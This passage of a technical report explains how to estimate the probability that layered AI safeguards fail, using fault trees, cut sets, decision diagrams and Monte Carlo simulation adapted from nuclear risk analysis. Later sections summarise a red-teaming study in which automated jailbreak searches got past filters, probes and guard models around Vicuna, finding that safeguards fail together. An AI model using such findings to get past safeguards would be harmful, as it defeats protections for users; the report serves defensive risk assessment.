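The rare-event approximation can't explain all of this, because it only makes results too high. Epstein attributed underestimates to the cut-off that drops improbable cut sets, and also blamed the way cut-set programs handle success branches. Epstein told the committee that accuracy depended heavily on the model, for reasons the researchers did not yet fully understand. The paper warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single test case.

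In Nusbaumer's results for Leibstadt, the cut-set and exact probabilities of failure were much closer. The table compares them for three sets of safety systems under ordinary conditions.

| Systems | Basic events | Cut sets | Exact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure core spray | 569 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.03% |
| Two residual heat removal trains | 1,946 | 0.000783 | 0.000777 | 0.72% |
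| All emergency core cooling | 3,650 | 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.20 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.05% |

The Leibstadt analysts had deliberately kept likely events to a minimum in this model, which favoured the approximation. When Nusbaumer raised the failure probabilities to represent strong earthquakes, the cut-set results moved away from the exact ones. Nusbaumer concluded that the usual approach is accurate for ordinary equipment failures but fails for earthquakes and other cases where the probabilities are much higher.

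A small fault tree of AI safeguards needs no cut-off, so it avoids the underestimates caused by dropping cut sets. But an approximation that was accurate for rare pump failures at Leibstadt may be inaccurate when refusal training has a failure probability of 0.9.

The work at Leibstadt also shows how large an exact calculation can be. The diagram for all the emergency cooling systems had more than 1.5 million nodes. Epstein showed the committee a smaller diagram from the same thesis, which represented about a billion cut sets with 37,000 nodes.

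### Trees with tens of safeguards

Fault trees for AI safeguards are likely to be far smaller than this. The tree for a company with ten routes to harm and four safeguards on each would have forty basic events, or fewer if the routes share safeguards.

An exact calculation is certain to be feasible for up to about twenty events. Even with the worst order and no tests deleted or merged, a diagram of twenty events needs at most 2²⁰ − 1 tests, or about a million. Basgöze and colleagues handled larger diagrams on a desktop computer.

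Above twenty events there is no such guarantee, but the test results are encouraging. Basgöze and colleagues ran three programs on 215 fault trees, allowing each calculation five minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory. The trees included:

- 40 from a standard benchmark collection, with 25 to 1,567 basic events
- 14 models of fire sprinklers, railway stations and parts of a canal lock, with 22 to 184 basic events
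- 161 that a program had generated at random, with 150 or 500 basic events

Most of the top-event probabilities took less than a second to calculate, including those for all 14 sprinkler, railway and lock models. These models are probably the best guide to a tree that an analyst would draw for AI safeguards, because people designed them to describe real systems of roughly the right size. Some of the larger trees exceeded the limits in some tests, mainly when the programs had to list all the minimal cut sets. Calculating the probability alone was much faster, so an analyst who needs only the probability should not ask for the list.

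A tree with forty events could still be difficult if many of its safeguards appeared in many combinations. The analyst would find out quickly, because a program that runs out of memory while building the diagram doesn't give even a rough answer. The first remedy to try is a different order for the events. Analysts with models of thousands of events also combine diagrams with cut sets or use simulation.

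### Software

All three programs in the comparison are free. Basgöze and colleagues describe SCRAM and their own program, Storm-dft, as open source, and XFTA as free to use.

| Program | Version tested | Notable in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-dft | 1.6.3 | Fastest when evaluating one tree for many sets of probabilities |
| SCRAM | 0.16.2 | Smallest diagrams, sometimes by more than a factor of ten |
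| XFTA | 2.0.1 | Faster than Storm-dft on small trees |

For larger trees, Storm-dft was more than ten times as fast as the other two at calculating the probability of failure at 10,000 points in time. The same feature would suit an analyst who wants to try thousands of combinations of uncertain inputs. But the version in the comparison didn't support NOT gates, so it couldn't directly calculate the probability of a sequence such as "A holds, then B fails". The analyst would have to use Park and Jung's subtraction instead, which is safe here because both terms are exact.

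The versions are from 2022 or earlier, and SCRAM's is from 2018. An analyst should check that someone still maintains a program before relying on it.

Running the same tree through two programs is also a useful check. Epstein complained to the committee in 2007 that analysts could hardly ever do this because each program stored models in its own format. SCRAM and XFTA can both read a common format, Open-PSA, which makes the comparison easier. All three programs gave the same answers in the tests by Basgöze and colleagues, so a disagreement would suggest that the analyst had entered the tree incorrectly.

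For a small tree, a few lines of code can check the result independently. The following Python program goes through every combination of events in the running example and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

```python
from itertools import product

p = {"W": 0.05, "R": 0.9, "M": 0.7, "C": 0.4}
total = 0

for outcome in product([True, False], repeat=len(p)):
    e = dict(zip(p, outcome))
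    if e["W"] or (e["R"] and (e["C"] or e["M"])):
        weight = 1
        for name, happened in e.items():
            weight *= p[name] if happened else 1 - p[name]
        total += weight

print(round(total, 4))   # 0.7511
```

To use it for another tree, the analyst changes the probabilities and the line that begins with "if". It doesn't use cut sets or a decision diagram, so an error in either can't affect it. The number of combinations doubles with each added event. Twenty events give about a million combinations, which an ordinary laptop can check in seconds. Forty give about a trillion, so a decision diagram is the practical choice.

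## Partial diagrams and simulation for large models

A model of a whole nuclear plant can have thousands of basic events, and a program that tries to build a single decision diagram for it will usually run out of memory. In *Quantification of MCS with BDD, Accuracy and Inclusion of Success*, Wang, Bäckström and Krcal (2014) considered full diagrams unrealistic for the plant models of the time. Analysts of such models either use a diagram for the part where it matters most and a method that needs less computation for the rest, or simulate the whole model. A fault tree with tens of AI safeguards doesn't need these methods, but a company that modelled all its products, user groups and types of harm together might.

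### Solving the largest cut sets exactly

EPRI's program ACUBE (Advanced Cutset Upper Bound Estimator) starts from a list of minimal cut sets that other software has produced. According to Jung, it works in four steps:

1. Sort the cut sets by probability and divide them into a major group, with the most probable ones, and a minor group.
2. Build a decision diagram for the major group and calculate its exact probability.
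3. Calculate the min-cut upper bound for the minor group.
4. Combine the two results as if the groups were independent: 1 − (1 − P(major)) × (1 − P(minor)).

The overlap between two cut sets can't be more probable than either one, so an improbable cut set can add only a little double counting. Jung reports that in most practical models the bulk of the overestimate comes from the most probable cut sets.

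Suppose the company with ten language classifiers behind one refusal has two weak classifiers that each fail with probability 0.4 and eight that each fail with probability 0.01, again leaving M and W aside. The two largest cut sets then have probability 0.36 each, and the other eight have 0.009 each. If the diagram has room for only the two largest, it gives 0.576 for them. The min-cut upper bound for the other eight is 0.070, and the combined result is 0.606. The exact answer is 0.601, the min-cut upper bound for the whole list is 0.619, and the sum of all ten cut set probabilities is 0.792.

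The four results always come in this order:

exact ≤ ACUBE ≤ min-cut upper bound ≤ sum

ACUBE's result can't be below the exact value because groups that share failures overlap at least as often as independent groups would. It can't be above the min-cut upper bound because, for the major group, ACUBE replaces that bound with an exact figure that is no higher. Jung states this ordering only for models without negations, where no cut set includes a safeguard working. The ordering also needs a complete list of cut sets, since ACUBE can't restore any that a cut-off has removed.

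The diagram's result alone is a lower bound, because adding cut sets can only raise the probability of harm. An analyst who runs ACUBE therefore knows that the probability in this example is between 0.576 and 0.606.

ACUBE corrects only the overlap between cut sets. If the list of cut sets leaves out the probability that safeguards succeed, ACUBE's result does too. Han and colleagues tested it on a small event tree, where it gave 0.0363 for a sequence with an exact frequency of 0.0178. It was much more accurate for the total in their earthquake model. At the strongest shaking, where the sum was 32.7 times the simulated value, ACUBE matched the simulation. Over all five shaking strengths, it was 3% too high.

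### When the remainder is no longer small

RiskSpectrum divides its list of cut sets in a similar way. It first estimates the total with the min-cut upper bound, and the user chooses what percentage of that total determines where the list divides. It also saves memory by treating less important events approximately, using the min-cut formula to combine the cut sets that contain such an event with those that don't.

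In *MCS BDD*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2016) tested how quickly the result improves as more cut sets go into the diagram. One of their cut set lists came from a model in which damage was likely once the initiating event had happened. The table compares each result with their most detailed calculation.

| Cut sets in the diagram | Nodes | Seconds to build | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 22% |
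| 189 | 186 | 0.009 | 1.0% |
| 726 | 865 | 0.009 | 0.1% |
| 2,241 | 3,401 | 0.04 | 0.01% |
| All 9,899 | 1,965,378 | 110 | reference |

The last calculation also treated more events exactly, which accounts for some of its extra nodes. Even so, 2% of the cut sets were enough to remove nearly all the error.

This works only if the remaining cut sets are improbable. In a strong earthquake, thousands of cut sets may each be likely, and they share many events. Bäckström and colleagues (2026) explain that a threshold of 1% may then put almost the whole list into the diagram. If the diagram exceeds its node limit, RiskSpectrum automatically raises the threshold, which moves likely cut sets back into the part whose probability it only bounds.

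If each of the ten classifiers fails with probability 0.4, every cut set has probability 0.36, so no choice of major group is better than another.

| Cut sets in the diagram | Combined result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.953 |
| 9 | 0.930 |
| 10 (exact) | 0.895 |

Putting five of the ten cut sets into the diagram removes only 7% of the error, and putting in nine still leaves more than a third of it. Every cut set outside the diagram shares R with those inside it, and the combining formula does not account for this. In such a small tree the analyst could factor R out, but a plant model rarely has one event that belongs to every cut set.

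In practice, the diagram may hold only a small part of the list. *A Simple Approach to Calculate CDF with Non-rare Events* (Lim, 2021) reports results for a Korean plant from BeEAST, another program that converts cut sets into a diagram. For one group of earthquake accidents, BeEAST converted 13,574 of 87,760 cut sets. There are usually only a few dozen likely earthquake failures, and Lim's alternative is to write their successes into the fault tree so that the cut sets involving them don't overlap. The rare equipment failures are handled as usual. BeEAST's frequency for that group was 11% higher than Lim's. Since Lim's method also overestimates the frequency, the partly converted list was probably at least 11% too high. Lim considers the difference negligible, and it is small compared with the error in the uncorrected sum, since that sum was four times Lim's figure.

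The Leibstadt results may also understate how far off the min-cut upper bound was. The calculated frequency of core damage kept falling as Zvoncek and Nusbaumer put more of the list into the diagram, until RiskSpectrum reached its memory limit. For earthquakes, they had to use a smaller diagram than for the other hazards.

### Events that exclude each other

Two events are mutually exclusive if they can't both happen. Bäckström and colleagues give the example of maintenance on two systems that can't be out of service at the same time. An AI company's risk model would include such events if the company gave half of its accounts an old version of its safeguards and the other half a new version.

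The min-cut formula can give too low a result for cut sets that exclude each other, so RiskSpectrum has added the two results when both parts of a divided list contain mutually exclusive events. The sum can't underestimate the risk, but it double-counts any overlap between cut sets for the same version.

Suppose that an attacker on the old version has two independent routes to harm, which work with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. On the new version the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. The exact probability of harm is

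0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.44 + 0.36 = 0.80.

If the diagram contains only the likelier route for each version, it gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70. Adding the other two routes, 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, brings the total to 1.05, which is worse than using no diagram, because a probability can't exceed 1. Calculated separately for each version, the min-cut upper bound is 0.52 for the old and 0.405 for the new, which add up to 0.925.

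Bäckström and colleagues (2026) remedy this by putting the remaining cut sets into the diagram in condensed form. The program groups those that contain the same mutually exclusive event, calculates the min-cut upper bound for the group, and treats the group as a single event with that probability. They call this event an OR module because it occurs if any of its cut sets does. Each module goes into the branch where it belongs, and cut sets without any mutually exclusive event get a module of their own. In the example, each version's second route becomes a module in that version's branch. The result is 0.80, which is exact here because the modules share no other events with the rest of the diagram.

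The program leaves a third part of the list, the least probable cut sets, outside the diagram to keep the calculation fast. It keeps this part small enough that adding it makes no significant difference.

The OR modules don't solve the problem of the ten classifiers. The diagram treats a module as independent of everything else in its branch, even though R is in both. Bäckström and colleagues show that without mutually exclusive events, inserting a module gives the same result as the old combining formula. With five classifiers in the diagram and five in a module, the result would still be 0.982. The paper explains the method with algebra and gives no test results, so it doesn't show how much a real earthquake model would gain.

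### Diagrams for parts of the model

An analyst can divide the fault tree before producing the list of cut sets, rather than dividing the list afterward. The calculation can then include the probability that a safeguard works. In 2024, Han proposed a way to do this for large safety systems. The analyst separates a system's likely failures from its rare ones, converts only the likely part into disjoint products, and runs the rest through the usual software.

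Suppose an attacker outwits route A's safeguards with probability 0.9, and a rare outage disables them with probability 0.01. Route B's safeguards fail with probability 0.5. The exact probability of "A holds, then B fails" is 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.0495. The delete-term approximation assumes A is certain to hold, which gives 0.5. Han's method keeps the 0.1 and omits only the 0.99, which gives 0.05.

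Han suggests finding the likely part by calculating the system's cut sets and taking either those that make up 95–99% of its failure probability or those with a probability of at least 0.1. The analyst doesn't have to remove these cut sets from the original tree, because the duplicates cancel out. At the end, the program must add the cut sets' probabilities, since many of the sets now contain successes.

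Han tested partial diagrams on the pilot earthquake model, which has 3,165 basic events, and again compared the results with the billion-trial simulation. Both calculations below use diagrams for the first part of the event tree, which covers the immediate damage from the earthquake. They differ only in how they treat the safety systems that respond afterwards. The table uses Han's labels for the sequences, and its last two columns give each result at strong shaking as a multiple of the simulated probability.

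| Sequence | Simulated probability | Standard deviation | Usual methods | Partial diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOOP-5 | 0.00388 | 0.08% | 2.68 | 1.01 |
| SSSLB-3 | 0.00021 | 0.7% | 2.43 | 1.02 |
| SLOOP-6 | 0.00106 | 0.33% | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| SLOOP-4 | 0.000000033 | 61% | 4.77 | 1.03 |
| All sequences | 0.964 | 0.00% | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The usual methods overestimated the total by only 1%, although they overestimated some sequences by a factor of two or more. About 99% of the total came from three sequences already solved exactly in the first part of the event tree, so errors in the others hardly affected it.

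The largest error in the table, a factor of 4.8, is also the least certain. Only about 33 of the billion trials ended in SLOOP-4, and a change of one standard deviation in the simulated value would put the factor anywhere from about 3 to 12. The factor of 2.7 for SLOOP-5 is much more reliable because it is based on nearly four million trials. With partial diagrams, every sequence was within 3.4% of the simulation at strong shaking. At moderate shaking the largest difference was 6%, but that sequence occurred in only eight trials.

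Individual sequences can have even larger errors when the total is nearly right. In *Comparison of various methods for Seismic PSA quantification*, Han (2023) applied a diagram to the cut sets of another large model. The total was only 4% too high, but seven of the twelve main sequences were 12 to 15 times too high because the list of cut sets omitted successes. When Han also used diagrams for the first part of the event tree, eleven of the twelve sequences were within 5% of the simulation, and the other was 25% too high.

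An AI company that only needs to know whether the overall risk is acceptable could use the total from either calculation. If it wants to know which route to close first, it needs accurate sequences.

### Simulation

Monte Carlo simulation doesn't need cut sets or a diagram. Soga, Higo and Miura (2024), in *A Hybrid Approach for a Multi-unit Probabilistic Risk Model*, describe the procedure. For each basic event, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens in that trial if the number is below the event's probability. The program then works through the gates to see whether the top event occurs. After many trials, the share in which it occurred is the estimate. For the running example, this takes a few lines of Python:

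```python
import random

p = {"W": 0.05, "R": 0.9, "M": 0.7, "C": 0.4}
n = 10_000
harmful = 0

for _ in range(n):
    e = {name: random.random() < prob for name, prob in p.items()}
    if e["W"] or (e["R"] and (e["C"] or e["M"])):
        harmful += 1

print(harmful / n)   # close to 0.751
```

The method counts each harmful trial once, however many cut sets occur in it, so there is no overshoot. It handles successes and mutually exclusive events without special treatment, provided the program samples them correctly. The only error is random, and the analyst can calculate its likely size.

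Let P be the true probability of harm and n the number of independent trials. The number of harmful trials has mean nP and variance nP(1 − P). Dividing the number by n gives the estimate, and divides the variance by n², so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − P) / (nP))

With P = 0.75 and 10,000 trials, this is about 0.6%. For the example's exact value of 0.7511, about 95% of such runs would give a result between 0.743 and 0.760.

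The formula also gives the number of trials needed for a relative error of 1%:

| Probability of harm | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7511 (running example) | 3,300 |
| 0.05 | 190,000 |
| 0.0005987 (running example with rare failures) | 17 million |
| 0.000001 | 10 billion |

Dividing the example's failure probabilities by a hundred makes the sum almost exact, but simulation then takes about five thousand times as much computation. Simulation takes little computation when harm is likely, which is also when the sum tends to be least accurate.

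The number of trials needed depends on the probability of the result being estimated. Even when a campaign is very likely to end in harm, one particular sequence may be rare and need many more trials. The probability of avoiding harm also takes more trials to estimate when it is small. In the example it is 0.2489, and 10,000 trials estimate it with a relative error of 1.7%.

Han and colleagues ran only 100,000 trials for the earthquake model on which ACUBE's result was 3% higher than the simulation's. If the probability of core damage at the weakest shaking was about 0.01, the formula gives a simulation error of about 3% there, so a difference of that size wouldn't show that ACUBE was wrong.

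Soga and colleagues tested simulation on an invented event tree with 1,227 basic events. Ten million trials gave a probability of 0.0025 with a relative error of 0.6%. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of trials and, when they copied the tree to represent several reactors, to the number of reactors. The trials are independent, so a program can easily divide them among many processors.

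But simulation doesn't produce a list of minimal cut sets, because the failures in a harmful trial usually include some that weren't needed to cause the harm. Measuring the importance of every event takes extra calculation, and very rare sequences may never occur in any trial. Importance sampling helps with rare sequences by making failures more frequent and then correcting for this, but Soga and colleagues note that the analyst would have to simulate each sequence separately.

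### Choosing a method

| Model | What the analyst needs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of events | Any result | Full decision diagram |
| Thousands of events, all rare | Total and cut sets | Sum or min-cut upper bound |
| Thousands of events, some likely | Total only | Simulation, if the top event is likely |
| Thousands of events, some likely | Total and cut sets | ACUBE or a similar program |
| Thousands of events, some likely | Accurate sequences and cut sets | Partial diagrams, checked by simulation |

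For a model with hundreds of events, the analyst should try a full diagram first, since a failed attempt takes little effort. Nuclear analysts have another reason to keep the list of cut sets, because they often edit it after the calculation, for instance to account for operators who recover from a failure. Han and colleagues note that their simulation program can't include such changes unless the analyst builds them into the fault tree.

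An AI company whose model is too large for a diagram should probably start with simulation. The total probability of harm from a determined attacker is likely to be high enough to estimate with a few thousand trials, and the analyst can record the sequence of events in each trial with almost no extra work. Partial diagrams are worth the additional work if the company also needs the cut sets, or the probability of a sequence too rare to simulate.

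## Safeguards that fail together

A binary decision diagram counts every harmful campaign exactly once, but the probability of each path is still found by multiplying the probabilities along it. The calculation gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 that the refusal training and the monitoring both fail, which is right only if the two failures are independent. Safeguards around an AI model all face the same attacker with the same goal, so a reviewer should doubt that their failures are independent.

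Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if every technique for making AI systems behave safely failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would protect no better than using one. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them to see how much the weaknesses overlap. An analyst building a fault tree also needs to know how much a given overlap changes the probability of harm.

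### Correlation between two failures

The usual measure of dependence is correlation, written ρ. Let two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Their correlation is the probability that both fail minus the product p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two failures. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

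When ρ is 0, the probability that both safeguards fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. For R and C, the square root is 0.147, so a correlation of 0.2 raises the probability that both fail from 0.36 to 0.389.

A correlation of 1 is impossible here because the refusal training and the classifier have different failure probabilities. They can't both fail more often than the classifier fails, so the joint probability is at most 0.40. The refusal training works in a tenth of campaigns, so the classifier can fail without it in at most 0.10 of campaigns, and the joint probability is at least 0.30. These bounds hold under any dependence and correspond to correlations from −0.41 to 0.27. In general, the joint probability lies between p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

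| Failure probabilities | Product | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Highest ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |

The last column is 1 divided by the larger of the two probabilities. As failures become rarer, summing the cut set probabilities becomes more accurate, but the products used to calculate those probabilities can be further off. If two failures each have a probability of 0.01, a correlation of only 0.1 makes their joint probability about eleven times the product.

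When an AND gate has two inputs with high failure probabilities, multiplying them can cause only a small error, but the possible error grows with more inputs. If five safeguards each fail half the time, the product is about 0.03, but the true probability that all five fail could be as high as 0.5 if they always fail together.

### Limits for the whole example

The same reasoning gives limits for the whole tree. Harm is most likely when the classifier and the monitoring fail in different campaigns, so that at least one of them always fails. Harm then occurs whenever the refusal training fails, which has probability 0.9. If attackers also reach an unprotected copy only in campaigns where the refusal training works, W adds its full 0.05, and the probability of harm is 0.95.

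Harm is least likely when the classifier fails only in campaigns where the monitoring also fails. At least one of the two then fails in 0.7 of campaigns. If the refusal training works only in campaigns from that group, 0.6 of all campaigns still end in harm. W adds nothing if it happens only in those campaigns.

With the same four inputs, the probability of harm can therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. By comparison, the min-cut upper bound was only 0.024 above the exact value for independent failures. Real safeguards are unlikely to be at either extreme, but an analyst who has only the four separate probabilities can't rule either out.

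### Easy and hard requests

All the safeguards could fail together because some requests are easier than others. Suppose half of all campaigns pursue easy requests and half pursue hard ones. An easy request might seem innocent enough to get past the refusal training and the classifier, and the attacker might finish before the monitoring team notices anything. Within each half, the failures are independent and W has probability 0.05.

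| | Easy half | Hard half | Average | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| R and C | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| R and M | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C or M | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R, and C or M | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Harm, including W | 0.972 | 0.468 | 0.720 | 0.751 |

Testing each safeguard alone would give the same average failure rates as before. R and C now fail together in 39% of campaigns instead of 36%, and R and M in 65% instead of 63%. Yet the probability of harm falls from 0.751 to 0.720.

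It falls because the tree also has an OR gate. When C and M tend to fail in the same campaigns, fewer campaigns have at least one of the two failures, and either failure is enough to defeat the back-up. This lowers the back-up's failure probability from 0.82 to 0.76. Correlated failures have the opposite effect at the AND gate above it, since R tends to fail when the back-up does, but R fails so often that this makes little difference.

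Correcting the cut sets for dependence makes their sum a worse estimate. With the correct joint probabilities, the sum rises from 1.04 to 1.09 (0.39 + 0.65 + 0.05) while the true value falls, so the overestimate grows from 38% to 51%. The min-cut upper bound becomes 0.797, which is 11% too high instead of 3%.

Dependence between failures raises the risk in the redesigned stack described earlier, in which any one safeguard can stop a campaign. With independent failures, that design had a probability of harm of 0.289. With the easy and hard requests, all three safeguards fail in 63% of the easy campaigns and 4% of the hard ones, and the probability of harm rises to 0.368, an increase of 27%. In the original design, the same dependence lowered the risk by 4%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and the analyst has to look at the gates to tell which.

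### Correlations measured in real safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the extent to which safeguards fail on the same requests. They ran search A, the larger of their two automated attacks, separately against each of the seven safeguards around Vicuna. They did this three times with the same 100 requests and recorded which requests got a harmful answer. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

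The experiment gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the attack and the requests already explain. The researchers also ran the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the average correlation between those runs was 0.620, about the same as between attacks on two different safeguards. Five pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, which is within the range of correlations between the runs without a safeguard (0.564 to 0.658).

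Much of the agreement comes from the difficulty of the requests. Accounting for how often each request succeeded against the bare model reduced the average correlation for the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The reduction was 48% with the smaller search and 34% on Llama-2, so difficulty was an important common cause in every case, though to varying degrees.

A fault tree needs the joint failure probability whatever causes the correlation, but the cause matters when the company decides what to do about it. If two safeguards fail together because some requests are easy to get past safeguards, replacing one with a different type of filter may not help.

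The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. The guard failed so rarely that its correlations could not have been high, so these low values don't show that it fails almost independently of the others. With failure rates of 0.03 for the guard and 0.72 for the filter for unusual text, the largest possible correlation is about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. Nearly all the requests that got past the guard also got past the filter.

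### Whole stacks were weaker than their parts implied

The researchers also attacked a system that combined several safeguards, where the attack had to get past all of them at once. The product column in the table is the separate failure rates multiplied together. The next column gives the share of requests that got past every safeguard when each was attacked separately, so it already includes the correlation between their failures.

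| Stack | Product of separate rates | Got past each one separately | Got past the assembled stack | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter and text statistic | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two probes of the model's internal activity | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Text statistic and vote over altered prompts | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| All six except the guard model | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

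Multiplying the six safeguards' separate failure rates gives an estimate that 14% of requests would get through, but 57% did. Counting the requests that defeated every safeguard separately raises the estimate only to 47%. No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone. The stack of six did better than its strongest member, but by less than the separate tests implied.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining gap to interactions between the safeguards, which separate tests can't reveal. For example, two of the six safeguards change what the model generates, which changes what the others act on. Chance could also account for part of the gap. Each search sometimes misses a request it could have broken, so requiring success in several separate searches gives too low a figure.

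The runs with no safeguard show how large this effect can be. One run succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation of 0.62 implies that two runs both succeeded on about 67%. Someone who mistook these runs for tests of two safeguards would predict that the pair lets through 67% of requests, but with no safeguard in place the attack still succeeds on 74%. The text filter and the text statistic blocked almost none of the prompts that search A produced, so the same effect may explain most of their gap.

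Adding the guard model made the stack much stronger. The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2% of requests and the guard alone let through 3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while only 60% of them were refused by at least one safeguard when each ran alone.

None of these figures belongs in a fault tree for a current product. The experiments used versions of Vicuna and Llama-2, small models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters. The attacks used single messages, not long conversations, and all drew on the same 100 requests. The method also works poorly on strong safeguards, because they rarely fail and so provide few failures to compare. On Llama-2, which resisted most attacks, the correlations between runs with no added safeguard ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

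Other work gives some support to the general finding that safeguards fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports correlated failures between pairs of AI models that judge whether an AI agent's actions are safe, even though the models in each pair came from different companies. It also cites much older work by Knight and Leveson, who tested the independence assumption on separately written versions of the same program and found that it failed.

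### Conditional probabilities

*Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) describes how an analyst can keep the decision diagram and change the probabilities in it. The analyst puts events that depend on one another into a group and finds the probability of each combination of failures and successes in the group. The probability of a path through the diagram is then the joint probability for the group times the probabilities of any independent events.

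In the example, R, M and C form a group and W is independent. The diagram has the same three harmful paths as before:

- W happens: 0.05
- W does not happen, but R and M do: 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.6175
- W and M do not happen, but R and C do: 0.95 × 0.055 = 0.05225

The total is 0.720, as in the table of easy and hard requests. The 0.055 is the probability that R and C fail while the monitoring works. It equals the probability that R and C both fail, 0.39, minus the probability that all three fail, 0.335.

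The analyst can also write this as a chain of conditional probabilities. Refusal training fails with probability 0.9, and given that failure, monitoring fails with probability 0.722. If monitoring works, the classifier fails with probability 0.22, not 0.4, because 80% of the campaigns that reach this point involve hard requests. A company could estimate these numbers directly by testing the classifier on the campaigns that reach it.

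Measuring every combination of failures becomes impractical as safeguards are added, but measuring pairs may be enough. If the company knew only the separate failure rates for R, C and M, and W were independent of them, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.905. If it also knew how often each pair fails together, the range would shrink to 0.715 to 0.725. It would need to measure C and M together even though they never appear in the same cut set.

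### Adding the common cause to the tree

When the analyst can name a shared cause, the model can include it as a separate basic event. Suppose that in a fifth of campaigns the attacker obtains a technique that defeats both the refusal training and the classifier. Call this event X. The analyst then has to lower the probabilities of R and C from other causes so that each safeguard's total failure rate stays the same.

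Subtracting 0.2 from each probability would be the rare-event approximation again. That would leave 0.7 for R's other causes, making R's total 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76 instead of 0.9. The correct values for the other causes are 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875 for R and 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 for C. X alone is enough to cause harm, so it forms a new minimal cut set. An exact calculation with these values gives 0.755.

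This common cause slightly raises the probability of harm, whereas the easy and hard requests lowered it. Harm requires both R and C, and X links them without affecting the monitoring. An analyst who knows only that "the safeguards are correlated" therefore can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with similar components. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.01 and the beta factor is 0.1, the shared cause has probability 0.001, ten times the product of the two failure probabilities. The method suits identical pumps better than it suits refusal training and a classifier, which have different failure rates and may share only some of their weaknesses.

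### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the example, a node for the difficulty of the request would have arrows to R, C and M. The table for C would contain two failure probabilities, 0.7 for easy requests and 0.1 for hard ones.

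The network gives the same 0.720 as the other methods and makes the estimates easy to update. If the company discovers that its classifier has failed in a campaign, the probability that the request was easy rises from 0.5 to 0.875, so the probability that the monitoring also fails rises from 0.70 to 0.85. If the failures were independent, the discovery would leave the probability of a monitoring failure at 0.70.

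The tables can become very large. A node that depends on ten others, each with two states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of their states. The analyst must also decide which arrows to draw, and a network with a missing arrow hides a dependence just as a fault tree does.

### Testing the assembled safeguards

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by testing all its safeguards together. It could use the staged campaigns suggested for estimating M, if they ran against the real product with every safeguard in place. In the example, about 70% of these campaigns would succeed without an unprotected copy. The analyst could enter that figure as the probability of a single basic event, "safeguards defeated", and combine it with W.

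A small test is enough when success is this likely. With 100 independent campaigns, the standard error would be about five percentage points. The estimate would reflect every dependence between the safeguards, even ones nobody had thought of. But it would apply only to the attackers and requests in the test, and it wouldn't show which safeguard to improve, so the company would also need the separate failure records. It would have to repeat the test after changing the product.

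### Methods in current AI risk models

Published AI risk models have mostly moved towards Bayesian networks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses one, with parts of fault and event trees inside it, to combine the estimates for a whole attack. The paper multiplies the probabilities of steps an attacker must complete. For alternative routes to the same goal, it uses the same formula as the min-cut upper bound. When routes share a step, it calculates that step separately, which is the same remedy as taking R out of its two cut sets.

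Murray and colleagues recommend representing a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a node that affects several steps. When the cause is unknown, an analyst could use a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions with a chosen amount of dependence. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their models for simplicity. They also acknowledge that they don't model some plausible links, such as more people attempting an attack when it is more likely to succeed.

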